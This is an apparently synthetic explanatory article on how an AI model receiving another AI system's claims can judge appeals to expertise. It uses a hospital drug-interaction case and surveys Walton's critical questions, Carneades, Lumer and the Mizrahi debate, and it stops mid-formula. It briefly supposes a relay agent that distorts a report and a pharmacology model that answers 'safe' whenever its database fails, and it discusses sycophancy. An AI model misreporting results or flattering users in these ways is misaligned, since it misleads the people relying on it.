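# Teaching AI models to question appeals to other AI systems' expertise

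## When one AI system cites another as an expert

An appeal to expertise supports a claim by pointing out that an expert has asserted it. For example, a court may accept a cause of death because a pathologist testified to it. Philosophers and argumentation theorists have long studied such appeals, mostly those involving human experts and human listeners. AI models now receive them too, and the expert is often another AI system. During a task, a model may read that a specialist system has investigated a matter and reached a conclusion, and it must decide how much weight to give that conclusion. To do this well, the model should ask sensible questions about the cited system and adjust the weight according to the answers. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether training can teach a model to do this, and they draw on older work about how people decide whom to believe.

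### Models and agents

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it instead of writing its rules by hand, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of this training. In pre-training, they expose the model to an enormous body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside it whenever the model makes a mistake. In post-training, they refine the model, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that turn out to be factually correct. The finished model holds a great deal of information, but it cannot look anything up or run an experiment unless someone gives it the means. The report uses "AI system" for one or more models combined with other parts, such as web access, a chat interface or content filters. A "pharmacology model" may actually be a system that couples a language model to a drug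 database, and its reliability then depends on both.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. The agenda lists delegating tasks to other agents as one of the actions an agent can take, and delegation is the main way one model comes to depend on another's claims. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe a typical arrangement in which an orchestrator agent splits up a job and gives part of it to a sub-agent. An agent may also turn to a peer, or to a specialist machine-learning model with no notable agency of its own.

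A language model can receive claims from other AI systems in several forms. A specialist agent reports on its part of the job. A tool, such as an automatic checker of drug interactions, returns an output, and the tool may itself run on a model. A reviewing model gives a verdict on someone else's work. An agent passes on what a third system said, in which case the receiving model may never see the third system's own words. In each case, the claim arrives as text in the model's input, next to the user's request and everything else it has to read, and a sentence that reports a careful study can look exactly like one that reports a guess.

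### The drug-interaction case

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant whether a patient who already takes one drug can start a second. A coordinating agent, which assigns work to the hospital's AI systems, sends the assistant the message "According to the specialist pharmacology model, these two drugs are safe together." The assistant can't run a study of the drugs or inspect the pharmacology model. It has only the message and what it learned about the drugs in training.

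In this case the pharmacology model is the source system, the AI system whose word is the reason to believe the claim. The assistant is the receiving model, which must decide how far to believe it. The coordinating agent is a relay. It picked the expert, phrased the question and summarized the answer in a sentence, so it can introduce errors that the pharmacology model never made. Perhaps the original report covered healthy adults and the patient has failing kidneys. Perhaps it read "no interaction found in the database", which is a much weaker claim than "safe". Tomašev and colleagues worry that when A delegates to B and B to C, each agent may act as "an unthinking router". They are discussing instructions, but claims travel along the same chains.

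Most current tests of how models verify information would miss the problem. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe that these tests largely check whether a claim traces back to a source and whether the citation is correct. The hospital message could easily pass, since the pharmacology model may well have called the drugs safe, with or without good grounds. Marchal and colleagues want developers to also evaluate how well agents judge other agents' knowledge and trustworthiness.

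### Testimony and epistemic vigilance

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one party tells another, in court or out of it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling. If a man shows a friend the seashell in his pocket, she believes it is there because she has seen it. If he only tells her about it, she believes it because he told her. The hospital assistant is relying on what it has been told, as most people do most of the time, because nobody can master every subject.

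Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a hearer to believe what she is told. John Locke thought that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. His modern successors, the reductionists, hold that testimony gives knowledge only if the hearer has other grounds for accepting it, from perception or inference. Anti-reductionists follow Thomas Reid and treat trust in testimony as justified in itself. In Tyler Burge's version, a hearer may accept an intelligible assertion "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". For a reductionist, the assistant should hold back until it has some reason to trust the pharmacology model, whereas for an anti-reductionist it may accept the safety claim at once and withdraw if it finds reason to doubt it.

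Sperber and colleagues, drawing on psychology, argue that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which guard against the risk that others will misinform them by accident or on purpose. Vigilance is compatible with trust, but not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another enough to pass at close quarters because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else and pays more attention when somebody starts to weave about. They call several of their own assumptions rather speculative, but the concept has proved useful well beyond their paper.

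Vigilance has two targets, one of which is the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both vary with the topic and the occasion. An art dealer may be an excellent guide to Japanese prints in general but a poor one to the print she is trying to sell. The pharmacology model's competence depends on what it knows about these two drugs in this sort of patient. Benevolence is harder to apply to a machine, but the interests of whoever built or runs it are a rough counterpart. A hospital might reasonably interpret a safety verdict differently if the system came from the manufacturer of one of the drugs.

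A hearer can also question the content of a message by testing it against what she already believes. Suppose the assistant's training data included many warnings that the first drug slows the breakdown of the second, so the message conflicts with its background information. The assistant can discard the message if the source is poor, and it should correct itself if the source is strong and its background information is thin. The decision is harder when both look solid, because at least one of them must be wrong and the assistant can't tell which from the conflict alone.

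Sperber and colleagues also argue that confidence in the original source should fall as a chain of reports gets longer, because even if everyone in the chain had good reasons to trust the person before them, those reasons are fallible. For example, if the pharmacology model is right in 95 of 100 such cases, the coordinating agent reports it faithfully in 95 of 100, and the two kinds of error are independent, then the claim is both correct and faithfully reported in about 90 of 100.

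All of this concerns humans, and applying it to machines takes some care. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language-model agents, takes up the idea of monitoring others' reliability and motivations. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) examines how models weigh a source's identity and past record, and explicitly does not assume that they share human psychological mechanisms. Marchal and colleagues report a dispute over whether AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way people do. Some philosophers would therefore hesitate to call the pharmacology model's output testimony. The hospital would still have a problem, because "believing" the claim need only mean that the assistant bases its answer to the doctor on it, and the patient will take the tablets whether or not the output counts as testimony.

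### Deference and sycophancy

Deference means moving towards a source's answer because of the identity or expertise attributed to that source. It is easy to confuse with sycophancy, a much-studied fault in which a model agrees with its user at the expense of accuracy. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, distinguish sycophancy, which follows the user's preferences, from misjudging the sources a model draws on. Deference to a cited expert concerns how a model judges its sources.

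The hospital example can separate sycophancy from deference. If the coordinating agent's message stays fixed and the assistant's answer shifts when only what the doctor hopes to hear changes, that is sycophancy. If the doctor stays neutral and the answer shifts when "the specialist pharmacology model" is replaced with "a general-purpose chatbot", that is deference. The two can even pull in opposite directions. If the doctor suspects that the combination is dangerous, a sycophantic assistant would warn against it and a deferential one would approve it, and neither would have considered the drugs. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Tomašev and colleagues, for instance, also call it sycophancy when an agent is reluctant to challenge another agent's request.

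Deference should also be distinguished from sycophancy because deference is often correct. A competent specialist's verdict that two drugs are safe together is evidence that they are, while a doctor's wish that they be safe is not. Training that aimed to eliminate all deference would therefore be a mistake, because the model would learn to ignore useful evidence. Eliminating sycophancy would not have this problem.

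### Two errors, and the price of checking

The assistant can go wrong by believing a bad appeal to expertise. If the pharmacology model made a mistake, or the relay garbled its report, the doctor may prescribe a harmful combination. The assistant can also go wrong by rejecting a good appeal, so that a patient who could safely take the drugs goes without a useful treatment or waits while a human pharmacist repeats sound work. The second error draws less attention because its harm is less obvious.

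In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) writes about people who use AI, but his account of the two errors applies just as well to a model receiving another system's answers. He cites a physician audit that judged 5 to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions unsafe. Those were general chatbots, and a specialist system might do better or worse. At a similar rate, though, a model that accepted every answer would regularly accept unsafe ones, while a model that rejected every answer would discard many more acceptable answers than unsafe ones.

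Kubsch uses two quantities from signal detection theory to describe what can change in an evaluator. Sensitivity is how well the evaluator tells sound output from unsound, and the criterion is how readily it trusts output. An evaluator that only tightens its criterion accepts fewer bad claims but also rejects more good ones. To reduce both errors, it has to become more sensitive.

Why not have the assistant check everything? For the drug study it simply can't. Where checking is possible, it costs something, and Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out the consequences in a mathematical model. Their decision-maker is a human worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. Let the AI succeed with probability $p_a$ and the worker with probability $p_w$. Verification with effort $s$ catches an AI error with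 probability $\phi(s)$, and the worker then redoes the task. A delegated task ends well with probability

$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w .$$

Huang and colleagues illustrate their results with $p_a = 0.65$ and $p_w = 0.75$. Delegation without checking succeeds 65% of the time, compared with 75% for working by hand. Perfect detection of the AI's errors would raise delegation's success rate to about 91%. To break even with manual work, the worker has to catch roughly 38% of those errors.

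Some checking is worthwhile, but each further check takes more effort than the last. A quick look finds glaring mistakes, while a deeper check means recomputing the answer independently, cross-checking it against outside material or consulting a domain expert. A worker who recomputes everything has done the whole job herself and saved no effort by delegating. Kubsch similarly observes that a researcher who trusted no one would undo the division of labour that makes modern research possible. Tomašev and colleagues note that for a short, routine, low-stakes task, delegating and verifying can take more effort than the task is worth.

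The formula overstates the checker's accuracy because it assumes that a worker never mistakes a correct output for a wrong one, so it covers only the first of the two errors. It also assumes that a worker who catches an error can redo the task, which the hospital assistant cannot do. The assistant needs a check that takes less work than repeating the study but is more discriminating than reading the word "specialist" in a message.

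One approach gives the receiving model critical questions, a standard set from argumentation theory for testing appeals to expertise, and has it trust the appeal less when the answers are bad. Calibration trains AI systems to state a confidence that matches how often they are right, so the assistant could treat "90% sure" from the pharmacology model as a 90% chance of being right. In debate, AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

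## The argument from expert opinion and its critical questions

An argumentation scheme is a template for a common type of everyday argument, with premises and a conclusion whose particulars are left blank. Schemes often come with critical questions that help a listener decide whether to accept an argument of that type. Walton (2005), in *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, traces schemes back to Aristotle and credits Arthur Hastings's doctoral thesis with first matching critical questions to them systematically. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, abstracted schemes from real arguments he collected from newspapers and television. His scheme for the argument from expert opinion is the standard account of appeals to expertise.

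### The scheme and the six questions

The scheme has three premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in domain D.
- The claim A lies within D.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, one may plausibly take A to be true.

In the drug-interaction case, E is the pharmacology model, D is the study of how drugs interact, and A is the claim that the two drugs are safe together. The coordinating agent states only the third premise outright in its message. It hints at the first with the words "specialist pharmacology model", and the assistant has to supply the second.

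Six critical questions go with the scheme. Walton (2014), in *On a razor's edge*, says that he distilled them from a longer list while teaching students to handle such arguments. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. Expertise: how credible is E as an expert?
2. Field: does E's expertise cover the field that A belongs to?
3. Opinion: what did E say that implies A?
4. Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable?
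5. Consistency: does A agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does E have evidence for A?

The expertise question tests the premise that E is an expert. Walton and Gordon (2005), in *Critical questions in computational models of legal argument*, give the example of a medical examiner who testifies about DNA. A lawyer would ask whether she is a doctor, whether she is a specialist and how much forensic experience she has. Similarly, the assistant could ask how often the pharmacology model's earlier verdicts on drug pairs were correct.

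The field question tests the premise that A lies within D. A system that predicts how quickly the body clears a single drug may have little expertise in pairs of drugs. The opinion question tests the premise that E asserted A. If the coordinating agent had turned "no interaction found in the database" into "safe", this question would expose the error.

The trustworthiness, consistency and backup evidence questions concern assumptions that the scheme leaves unstated. The trustworthiness question is whether the source is honest and objective, which a drug manufacturer's own system might not be, however expert it is. For the consistency question, the assistant checks whether other experts, such as the hospital's pharmacists, agree. The backup evidence question is what the safety verdict is based on, which might be a clinical trial or only the drug's chemical resemblance to one known to be harmless.

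The boundaries between the six questions aren't exact. *On a razor's edge* lists bias, honesty and conscientiousness as sub-questions of expertise, while Walton and Gordon place honesty and objectivity under trustworthiness. A listener who asks all six questions will cover these matters under either grouping.

### Rebuttals and undercutters

All three premises can be true and the drugs can still be dangerous together, because a real expert speaking on her own subject can be wrong. The argument is therefore defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now, but new information may give reason to withdraw it. Deductive arguments are not defeasible. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, nothing else anyone learns about Socrates will weaken the conclusion that he is mortal.

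Walton explains the difference through modus ponens, the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The conditional has no exceptions in the strict form, but it does in the defeasible form, which Walton takes from the logician Bart Verheij. In that form, the reasoner holds the conclusion only as long as she knows of no exception that applies. Walton's example is a textbook argument that if a man has a good lawyer he will be acquitted, this man has a good lawyer, and so he will be acquitted. The textbook presents the argument as strict, but the other side may have a better lawyer or all the evidence. The conditional "if an expert says it, it is true" also has exceptions.

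The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that new information can defeat a defeasible argument. A rebuttal is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter challenges the link between the reason and the conclusion, but leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If the observer then learns that a red light is shining on it, its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so, though the object may still be red.

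A report that several patients fell ill on the combination would rebut the safety claim and give the assistant grounds to warn the doctor. The discovery that the pharmacology model answers "safe" whenever it loses contact with its database would be an undercutter, because dangerous pairs would then receive the same verdict as harmless ones. In that case, the assistant has about as much information about the drugs as it did before the message arrived, and it should tell the doctor that.

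The same finding can rebut one claim and only remove support from another. *On a razor's edge* discusses a marble statue of a youth that the Getty Museum bought in 1985 as an ancient Greek work. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that magnesium had leached out of its surface. He concluded that this must have taken many centuries and that no forger could have duplicated the statue. In the 1990s the marine chemist Miriam Kastner produced the same effect in a laboratory. Her result counts directly against Margolis's claim that forgery was impossible, but it only removes support from the claim that the statue is ancient, because it doesn't show that anybody forged it. The museum labeled the statue "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

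### Who has to answer

Critical questions take little effort to ask, so if asking one were always enough to defeat an appeal to expertise, a stubborn listener could defeat every appeal. But if the listener always had to prove that something was wrong, a speaker could cite an expert who had no evidence, and the appeal would stand until somebody showed that the evidence was missing. Argumentation theorists treat this as a problem about the burden of proof, the duty to supply a reason or lose the point. They call the party who makes the argument the proponent and the party who questions it the respondent. In the hospital, the coordinating agent is the proponent and the assistant is the respondent.

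In *Justification of Argumentation Schemes*, Walton put the whole burden on the proponent, so that any of the six questions suspends the argument until the proponent answers it. Walton and Gordon, writing in the same year, divided the questions into two groups. Someone who appeals to an expert assumes that the source is credible, works in the right field, said something that implies the claim and had evidence for it. The appeal makes little sense without those assumptions, so just asking about any of them weakens the appeal. Questions about trustworthiness and consistency require the respondent to provide support. A respondent who suggests that the expert is dishonest has to produce some sign of dishonesty, and one who suggests that other experts disagree has to say what those experts said.

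Carneades, Gordon's computer system for modelling arguments, builds this division into the scheme. It replaces the critical questions with three kinds of statements, which differ in how the system treats them before and after someone raises a doubt.

| Kind of statement | Before anyone raises a doubt | After someone raises a doubt | Statements in the expert-opinion scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Needs acceptance or support | The proponent must support it | E is an expert in D; A lies within D; E asserts A |
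| Assumption | Holds | The proponent must support it | E has evidence for A |
| Exception | Does not hold | The respondent must support it | E is unreliable; other experts contradict A |

The opinion question concerns an ordinary premise, in this case that the pharmacology model called the drugs safe. The assistant asks for the model's own words, and the coordinating agent forwards a report that reads "no interaction found in the database". The premise is therefore false, and the argument doesn't apply. If the coordinating agent had no report to forward, the premise would lack support and the argument would still fail.

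Carneades treats backup evidence as an assumption, so if nobody mentions evidence, the pharmacology model is presumed to have had some. Once the assistant asks what the evidence was, the coordinating agent has to supply it. If the agent doesn't answer, the argument fails, even though nobody has shown that the evidence is missing. If the agent names two trials that tested the drugs together, the argument stands again until the assistant asks another question.

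Carneades treats unreliability as an exception, so whoever raises it must support it with evidence. If the assistant only asks whether the pharmacology model is reliable, the coordinating agent may reply that it is unless the assistant can show otherwise, and the argument survives. If the assistant then finds in the hospital's incident log that the model approved two dangerous combinations last month, this evidence undercuts the argument. Carneades marks the safety claim as undecided rather than false, because an unreliable source's word is no reason to believe the opposite. The default presumption of reliability suits a licensed physician better than an unfamiliar AI system.

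Walton and Gordon compare two theories from the law of presumptions about how much evidence an exception needs. For example, the law presumes that a properly addressed and stamped letter arrived, but a man testifies that he checks his mail every day and never received it. Under the "bursting bubble" theory, his testimony is enough to let a jury drop the presumption. Under the Morgan-McCormick theory, he has to show that the letter more likely than not failed to arrive. Two entries in the incident log would probably defeat the appeal to the pharmacology model under the first theory, while the assistant might need an audit under the second. Walton and Gordon don't choose between the theories, but they prefer Gordon's approach to Verheij's because it lets users set the required proof for each issue instead of fixing it in advance.

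Carneades also needs a rule for when arguments on both sides survive questioning. It gives each argument a weight and compares the heaviest argument for the claim, with weight $p$, to the heaviest against it, with weight $c$. The weakest standard of proof, a "scintilla of evidence", requires only one applicable argument. Preponderance of the evidence requires $p > c$. Clear and convincing evidence also requires $p > \alpha$ and $p - c > \beta$. Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires all of these conditions and $c < \gamma$. The user chooses the thresholds $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

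For example, let $p = 0.7$, $c = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. The safety claim meets the clear and convincing standard but not proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the weight of the argument against it, $c$, exceeds the limit $\gamma$. A hospital could reasonably require the strictest standard for approving a drug combination and a weaker one for deciding whether a tablet should be taken with food.

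These rules don't specify where the weights come from. They also count only the heaviest argument on each side, so a second expert who agrees with the first adds nothing, and *On a razor's edge* acknowledges that Carneades had no solution to this. The scheme in the Carneades catalogue treats disagreement between experts as an exception, which cancels the argument outright. In Walton's own example of two experts who contradict each other, the system instead weighs the second expert's opinion as a separate argument against the claim. Weighing seems better when a mediocre specialist disagrees with a leading one, because the mediocre one's dissent shouldn't cancel the leading one's opinion.

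### When an appeal to authority is a fallacy

Logic textbooks long treated appeals to authority as a fallacy called *argumentum ad verecundiam*, literally the argument from modesty. John Locke, who gave it the name, described people who accept a learned man's opinion because contradicting him would look arrogant. Walton came to think that many such arguments are reasonable and that the fallacy lies in how people use them.

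On Walton's account, the appeal becomes fallacious when it shuts out the critical questions. A speaker may present the expert's word as beyond all doubt, or make anyone who questions it look presumptuous. The tactic works because people tend to give experts too much credit and feel awkward about challenging them on their own subject. Other appeals are merely defective. According to *On a razor's edge*, one of the most common defects in everyday appeals is failing to say who the expert is, so the listener can't ask questions about that person. "Studies show" and "experts agree" often have this defect. A listener can also err alone, by leaping from "an expert said it" to "it is true". Walton accuses Mizrahi, a critic who thinks expert opinion gives weak support at best, of building this leap into his version of the scheme.

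Some uncritical acceptance comes from confusing two kinds of authority. *Arguments from authority and expert opinion in computational argumentation systems* (Walton and Koszowy, 2017) separates expert opinion from deontic authority, which makes an action obligatory or permitted. A judge's order binds the people it addresses even if the judge knows less about the subject than they do, whereas an expert's opinion only gives people a reason to believe something.

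The coordinating agent has the authority to give instructions, so the assistant should normally do the work it assigns. That authority doesn't support the claim that the drugs are safe. An instruction to check the patient's kidney function is a reason to check it, but an instruction to "treat these drugs as safe" only tells the assistant what to assume and leaves their safety as doubtful as before. A model that has learned to follow instructions could easily miss this difference because both instructions arrive in the same message.

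### A pragma-dialectical version

The pragma-dialectical school of argumentation theory studies argument as an orderly way of resolving a difference of opinion. Wagemans, who works in that tradition, finds Walton's questions useful but unsystematic, because it isn't always clear which premise a question concerns or what counts as a good enough answer. The answer to "How credible is E?" is a matter of degree and the answer to "What did E say?" is a statement, so it isn't obvious what would make either answer satisfactory. The backup evidence question asks only whether evidence exists, so the answer can be "yes" even when the evidence is very poor.

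His version begins with a single reason for accepting A, which is that expert E asserted it. A second premise, usually unspoken, links this reason to the conclusion: E's assertion is a sign that A is acceptable. The critic can therefore doubt either that an expert asserted A or that the assertion is a sign of A's acceptability. Walton's questions about expertise, field and opinion address the first doubt, and those about trustworthiness, evidence and consistency address the second.

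The Carneades version avoids part of this criticism. It turns the questions into definite statements, each with a place in the argument, and divides them along the same line. Its three ordinary premises state what must hold for an expert to have asserted A, and its assumption and exceptions all concern the link. Two theorists with different starting points have arrived at nearly the same structure, which is some reason to think it is sound. Carneades adds a rule about who must answer, while Wagemans largely leaves the parties to agree on what counts as a satisfactory answer. But the complaint about backup evidence still holds, because Carneades too checks only whether the claim rests on evidence, however poor.

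### A deductive version

Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, argues that appeals to expertise don't need defeasible inference, because ordinary deductive logic can handle them if the uncertainty goes into a premise. His example is a vehicular homicide trial in which a forensic expert who has examined the skid marks testifies that the car was travelling at 75 miles per hour or more. The prosecutor's argument has two premises: the expert said this, and if the expert said it, then it is true. The conclusion follows with certainty, so anyone who doubts it has to reject a premise, nearly always the conditional.

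Walton objected that a deductive reading rests on a universal rule that whatever an expert says is true, which would make the argument rigid and fallacious. Wehr replies that the prosecutor needs only a conditional about this expert and this statement. If someone challenges that conditional, she can replace it with the skid-mark measurements, the weight of the car and the physics of friction.

Wehr's reply answers the objection about universal rules, but Walton has another. If the man with a good lawyer is convicted, the deductive logician has to say that "if he has a good lawyer he will be acquitted" was false all along. Walton would rather call it a sound rule of thumb that had an exception. In practice, the two descriptions often lead to the same questions, because anything that would make the assistant suspend a defeasible argument would also make it reject Wehr's conditional. Wehr's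 format has the advantage of stating the weak point explicitly, in a sentence that a critic can attack.

The skid-mark example is strong, however, because the prosecutor can defend the conditional by setting out the expert's reasoning, and once she has done so, she barely needs the expert's authority. This limits the example's use, since the hospital assistant relies on the pharmacology model because it can't reconstruct the study. Wehr recommends deduction for important disputes with plenty of time, but a listener who has only an expert's word is rarely in that situation.

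### Lumer's epistemic objection

The philosopher Christoph Lumer asks why anyone who accepts the premises should accept the conclusion. In *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes* (2022), he examines the 104 schemes and sub-schemes in the standard compendium by Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. He judges 79 of them invalid, meaning that meeting their conditions doesn't guarantee an acceptable conclusion. He puts the argument from expert opinion among 18 that simple additions would repair.

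The main addition is a premise about how often experts are right. In *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* (2016), Lumer keeps Walton's three premises and adds two more:

- When an expert asserts a claim within her domain, the claim is true in about $w$ per cent of cases.
- The listener has no better relevant information about this expert and this claim.

The conclusion becomes "A has a probability of $w$ per cent". Lumer thinks this is clearer than "plausibly", which doesn't help a listener decide whether to take precautions in case the expert is wrong. The second addition makes the argument defeasible without any dialogue, because the argument stops applying as soon as better information is available. He also objects to judging an argument's quality by what a respondent happens to ask. A bad argument is still bad if its audience is gullible, and a reader can test a dead author's argument even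 though the author can't answer. The assistant may be in a similar position if the coordinating agent can't reply, but it can still ask itself the six questions.

Walton had already rejected a probabilistic version by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If experts are right 95% of the time and one says that A is true, A gets a probability of 0.95. If a second expert says that A is false, its falsehood also gets 0.95, and the two probabilities add up to 1.9 when they must add up to 1. Lumer answers that the second expert's statement is new relevant information, so the listener must discard both calculations and work out a new probability from both statements. He adds that Walton's scheme has a similar problem, since applying it to the same two experts leads to the conclusions both that A is true and that A is false. Carneades can avoid this contradiction because the two arguments block each other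 unless one outweighs the other.

Walton's early answer to the deeper question of what justifies the schemes was pragmatic. In *Justification of Argumentation Schemes* he conceded that there was no generally accepted system for evaluating defeasible arguments, and he defended the schemes by studying many real cases. These studies show that the schemes fit arguments that careful analysts found reasonable, but Lumer wants to know what makes those arguments reasonable. In 2013 Walton and Giovanni Sartor answered more directly that good arguments guide a reasoner with limited time and knowledge towards true beliefs and correct choices. Lumer considers this aim very close to his own, although he would add that the beliefs should be justified as well as true.

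Once both sides accept that aim, the remaining dispute is largely about whether a listener needs the number. Lumer admits that people often have no established frequency and must estimate one. He also accepts more than one method of calculation as correct, including Bayesian updating (*Arguments from Expert Opinion*, 2020). The choice of frequency matters too, because physicists and philosophers may differ in how often they are right, and so may doctors in general and honest doctors. For the pharmacology model, $w$ could be its success rate over all drug pairs, over pairs that include the first drug, or over patients with failing kidneys, and these rates could differ widely.

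## How much an expert's word should count

Lumer's version of the scheme depends on the percentage of an expert's claims that are true. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks this percentage is often so low that the argument fails. In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments* (2013), he calls an argument weak if its premises, even when true, give little or no support to its conclusion. Calling an argument weak is harsher than calling it "defeasible", since a defeasible argument can still give good support. If Mizrahi is right, the hospital assistant should give the pharmacology model's verdict almost no weight, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

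### Mizrahi's argument

The argument has two premises, and his critics disagree about which one to attack:

- **Reliability premise:** an appeal to an expert is weak unless the expert's saying that a claim is true makes it significantly more likely to be true.
- **Performance premise:** studies of experts show that their saying so does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true.
- Therefore, appeals to expert opinion are weak.

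Mizrahi restricts the conclusion to cases where we don't know whether the claim is true and the expert's word is the only reason to accept it. The conclusion doesn't apply when an expert reports what most of her field accepts, because the argument for the claim then rests on agreement among experts.

To support the reliability premise, he asks whether anyone would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. He supports the performance premise with studies. Philip Tetlock tracked many predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Attending physicians predicted elderly patients' wishes for end-of-life care no better than interns did, despite having spent much more time with the patients. According to David Freedman's survey of such research, about two-thirds of findings in top medical journals are rejected within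 a few years, and a physician's diagnosis has a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong enough to cause significant harm.

Mizrahi also denies that expert judgement is the best method available. At Cook County Hospital, emergency staff using their own judgement correctly diagnosed 75% of the chest-pain patients who were having a heart attack. When they followed a step-by-step procedure, they correctly diagnosed 95%.

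Only some of this evidence supports the performance premise. Tetlock's forecasters were close to chance, but dangerous errors in 1 diagnosis out of 12 are far fewer than a coin toss would produce. The end-of-life study compared senior doctors with junior ones, so it doesn't show that either group was guessing. All the studies concern human experts, and none measures a pharmacology model's accuracy.

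Mizrahi expects defenders to answer that critical questions can strengthen an appeal. He replies that if the expert has no evidence, the listener shouldn't accept the claim, and if the expert does have evidence, the listener accepts it partly because of that evidence and no longer just because the expert said so. He argues the same way about agreement with other experts. This shows that a careful listener rarely relies on an expert's word alone, but not that the expert's word is weak support. If the assistant learns that the safety verdict rests on two clinical trials it hasn't seen, it still depends on the pharmacology model's reading of them, but it now has a better reason to rely on it.

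### The replies

Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, accepts the reliability premise and attacks the performance premise. His best arguments are about the choice of studies. Experts report established facts and also make risky predictions, so a poor record at prediction doesn't show that their statements in general are unreliable. Nearly all the studies also come from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many factors interact and prediction may be unusually hard. Both points apply to the drug case. "Safe together" could be a report of a trial result or a guess based on the drugs' chemical structure, and Tetlock's findings are relevant only to the guess.

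Seidel's other arguments are less successful. He suggests that people who do no better than chance aren't experts, but admits that no evidence could then count against the claim that experts are reliable. The suggestion also wouldn't help the assistant, which has only been told that the pharmacology model is a specialist. He then argues that Mizrahi's scepticism undermines itself, because Mizrahi relies on researchers' reports to show that experts are unreliable.

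Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, rejects the charge of self-contradiction. Someone can consistently trust researchers to count failed forecasts while distrusting the forecasters, and anyone can often see whether a forecast came true. Hinton thinks Mizrahi's argument succeeds if reworded to cover only predictions by apparent experts, though he finds the reworded claim "rather uninteresting".

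Seidel had suggested that a football coach would predict results better than a coin. Hinton replies that the coach should be compared with an interested fan. Hinton's example is Mark Lawrenson, the BBC's football pundit, who competed against a celebrity guest each week of the 2014/2015 season. Lawrenson won 17 of these contests, lost 17 and drew 4. Hinton admits that one pundit's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that a person can know a great deal about a field without being especially good at forecasting it.

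In *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, David Botting (2018) attacks the reliability premise. He argues that testimony should preserve doubt, so citing an expert can't justify a stronger attitude than the expert's own. If the pharmacology model gives only a tentative judgment that the drugs are safe, the assistant is justified in only a tentative judgment too. On this view, an appeal to expertise can be a strong argument for a tentative belief. Botting also objects to the performance premise, because doing no better than non-experts is different from doing no better than chance.

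Mizrahi (2019), in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, replies that Botting confuses how strongly someone believes a conclusion with how well the premises support it. For example, the premises that few Americans are billionaires and that Jeff Bezos is American give weak support to the conclusion that he is a billionaire, however certain everyone is of it. This reply successfully defends the reliability premise, but Mizrahi's answer about chance fails. He argues that a novice knows nothing about the subject and so must be guessing, and that a guesser is right half the time. But the interns in the end-of-life study were trained doctors, and guessing gives 50% only when there are two equally likely answers.

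In a 2016 reply to Seidel, Mizrahi set a different standard, on which expert opinion counts as evidence only if it is significantly more likely to be true than non-expert opinion. This standard measures what the expert's status adds, but a statement can be good evidence even if that status adds nothing. If a general-purpose chatbot judged drug pairs as accurately as the pharmacology model, the word "specialist" would add nothing to the message, but a verdict from either system could still be good evidence. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi adds that experts have much the same cognitive biases as novices. Experts can still be more accurate, because they also have more information.

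Makuła (2022), in *The Devil is in the Framework*, attacks neither premise and calls the conclusion true but trivial. Mizrahi's definition excludes any appeal backed by evidence or by agreement among experts, which are the appeals Walton would call strong. Makuła therefore restates the thesis as "weak arguments from expert opinion are weak arguments". This is a fair criticism of Mizrahi's sweeping conclusion, but it assumes that nobody, including the expert, knows whether the claim is true. In this case, the assistant has seen no evidence itself, but the pharmacology model may have plenty, so the assistant still has to decide how far to believe the bare verdict.

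The performance premise therefore fails as a generalization about experts, though it may hold for forecasts in some fields. The reliability premise is reasonable but vague, because "significantly more likely" could mean more likely than before the expert spoke or more likely than not. Mizrahi uses both meanings, and his watch example shows how much they can differ. A twelve-hour dial has 720 minutes, so a random guess is right about 0.14% of the time. A watch that is right 55% of the time raises the probability of the minute it shows from 0.14% to 55%. Its reading is therefore strong evidence, even though the watch is too unreliable for everyday use.

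### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, separates the two meanings. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The listener starts with prior odds, hears the source assert A, and arrives at posterior odds:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{source says } A)}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{source says } A)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{source says } A \mid A)}{P(\text{source says } A \mid \text{not } A)}$$

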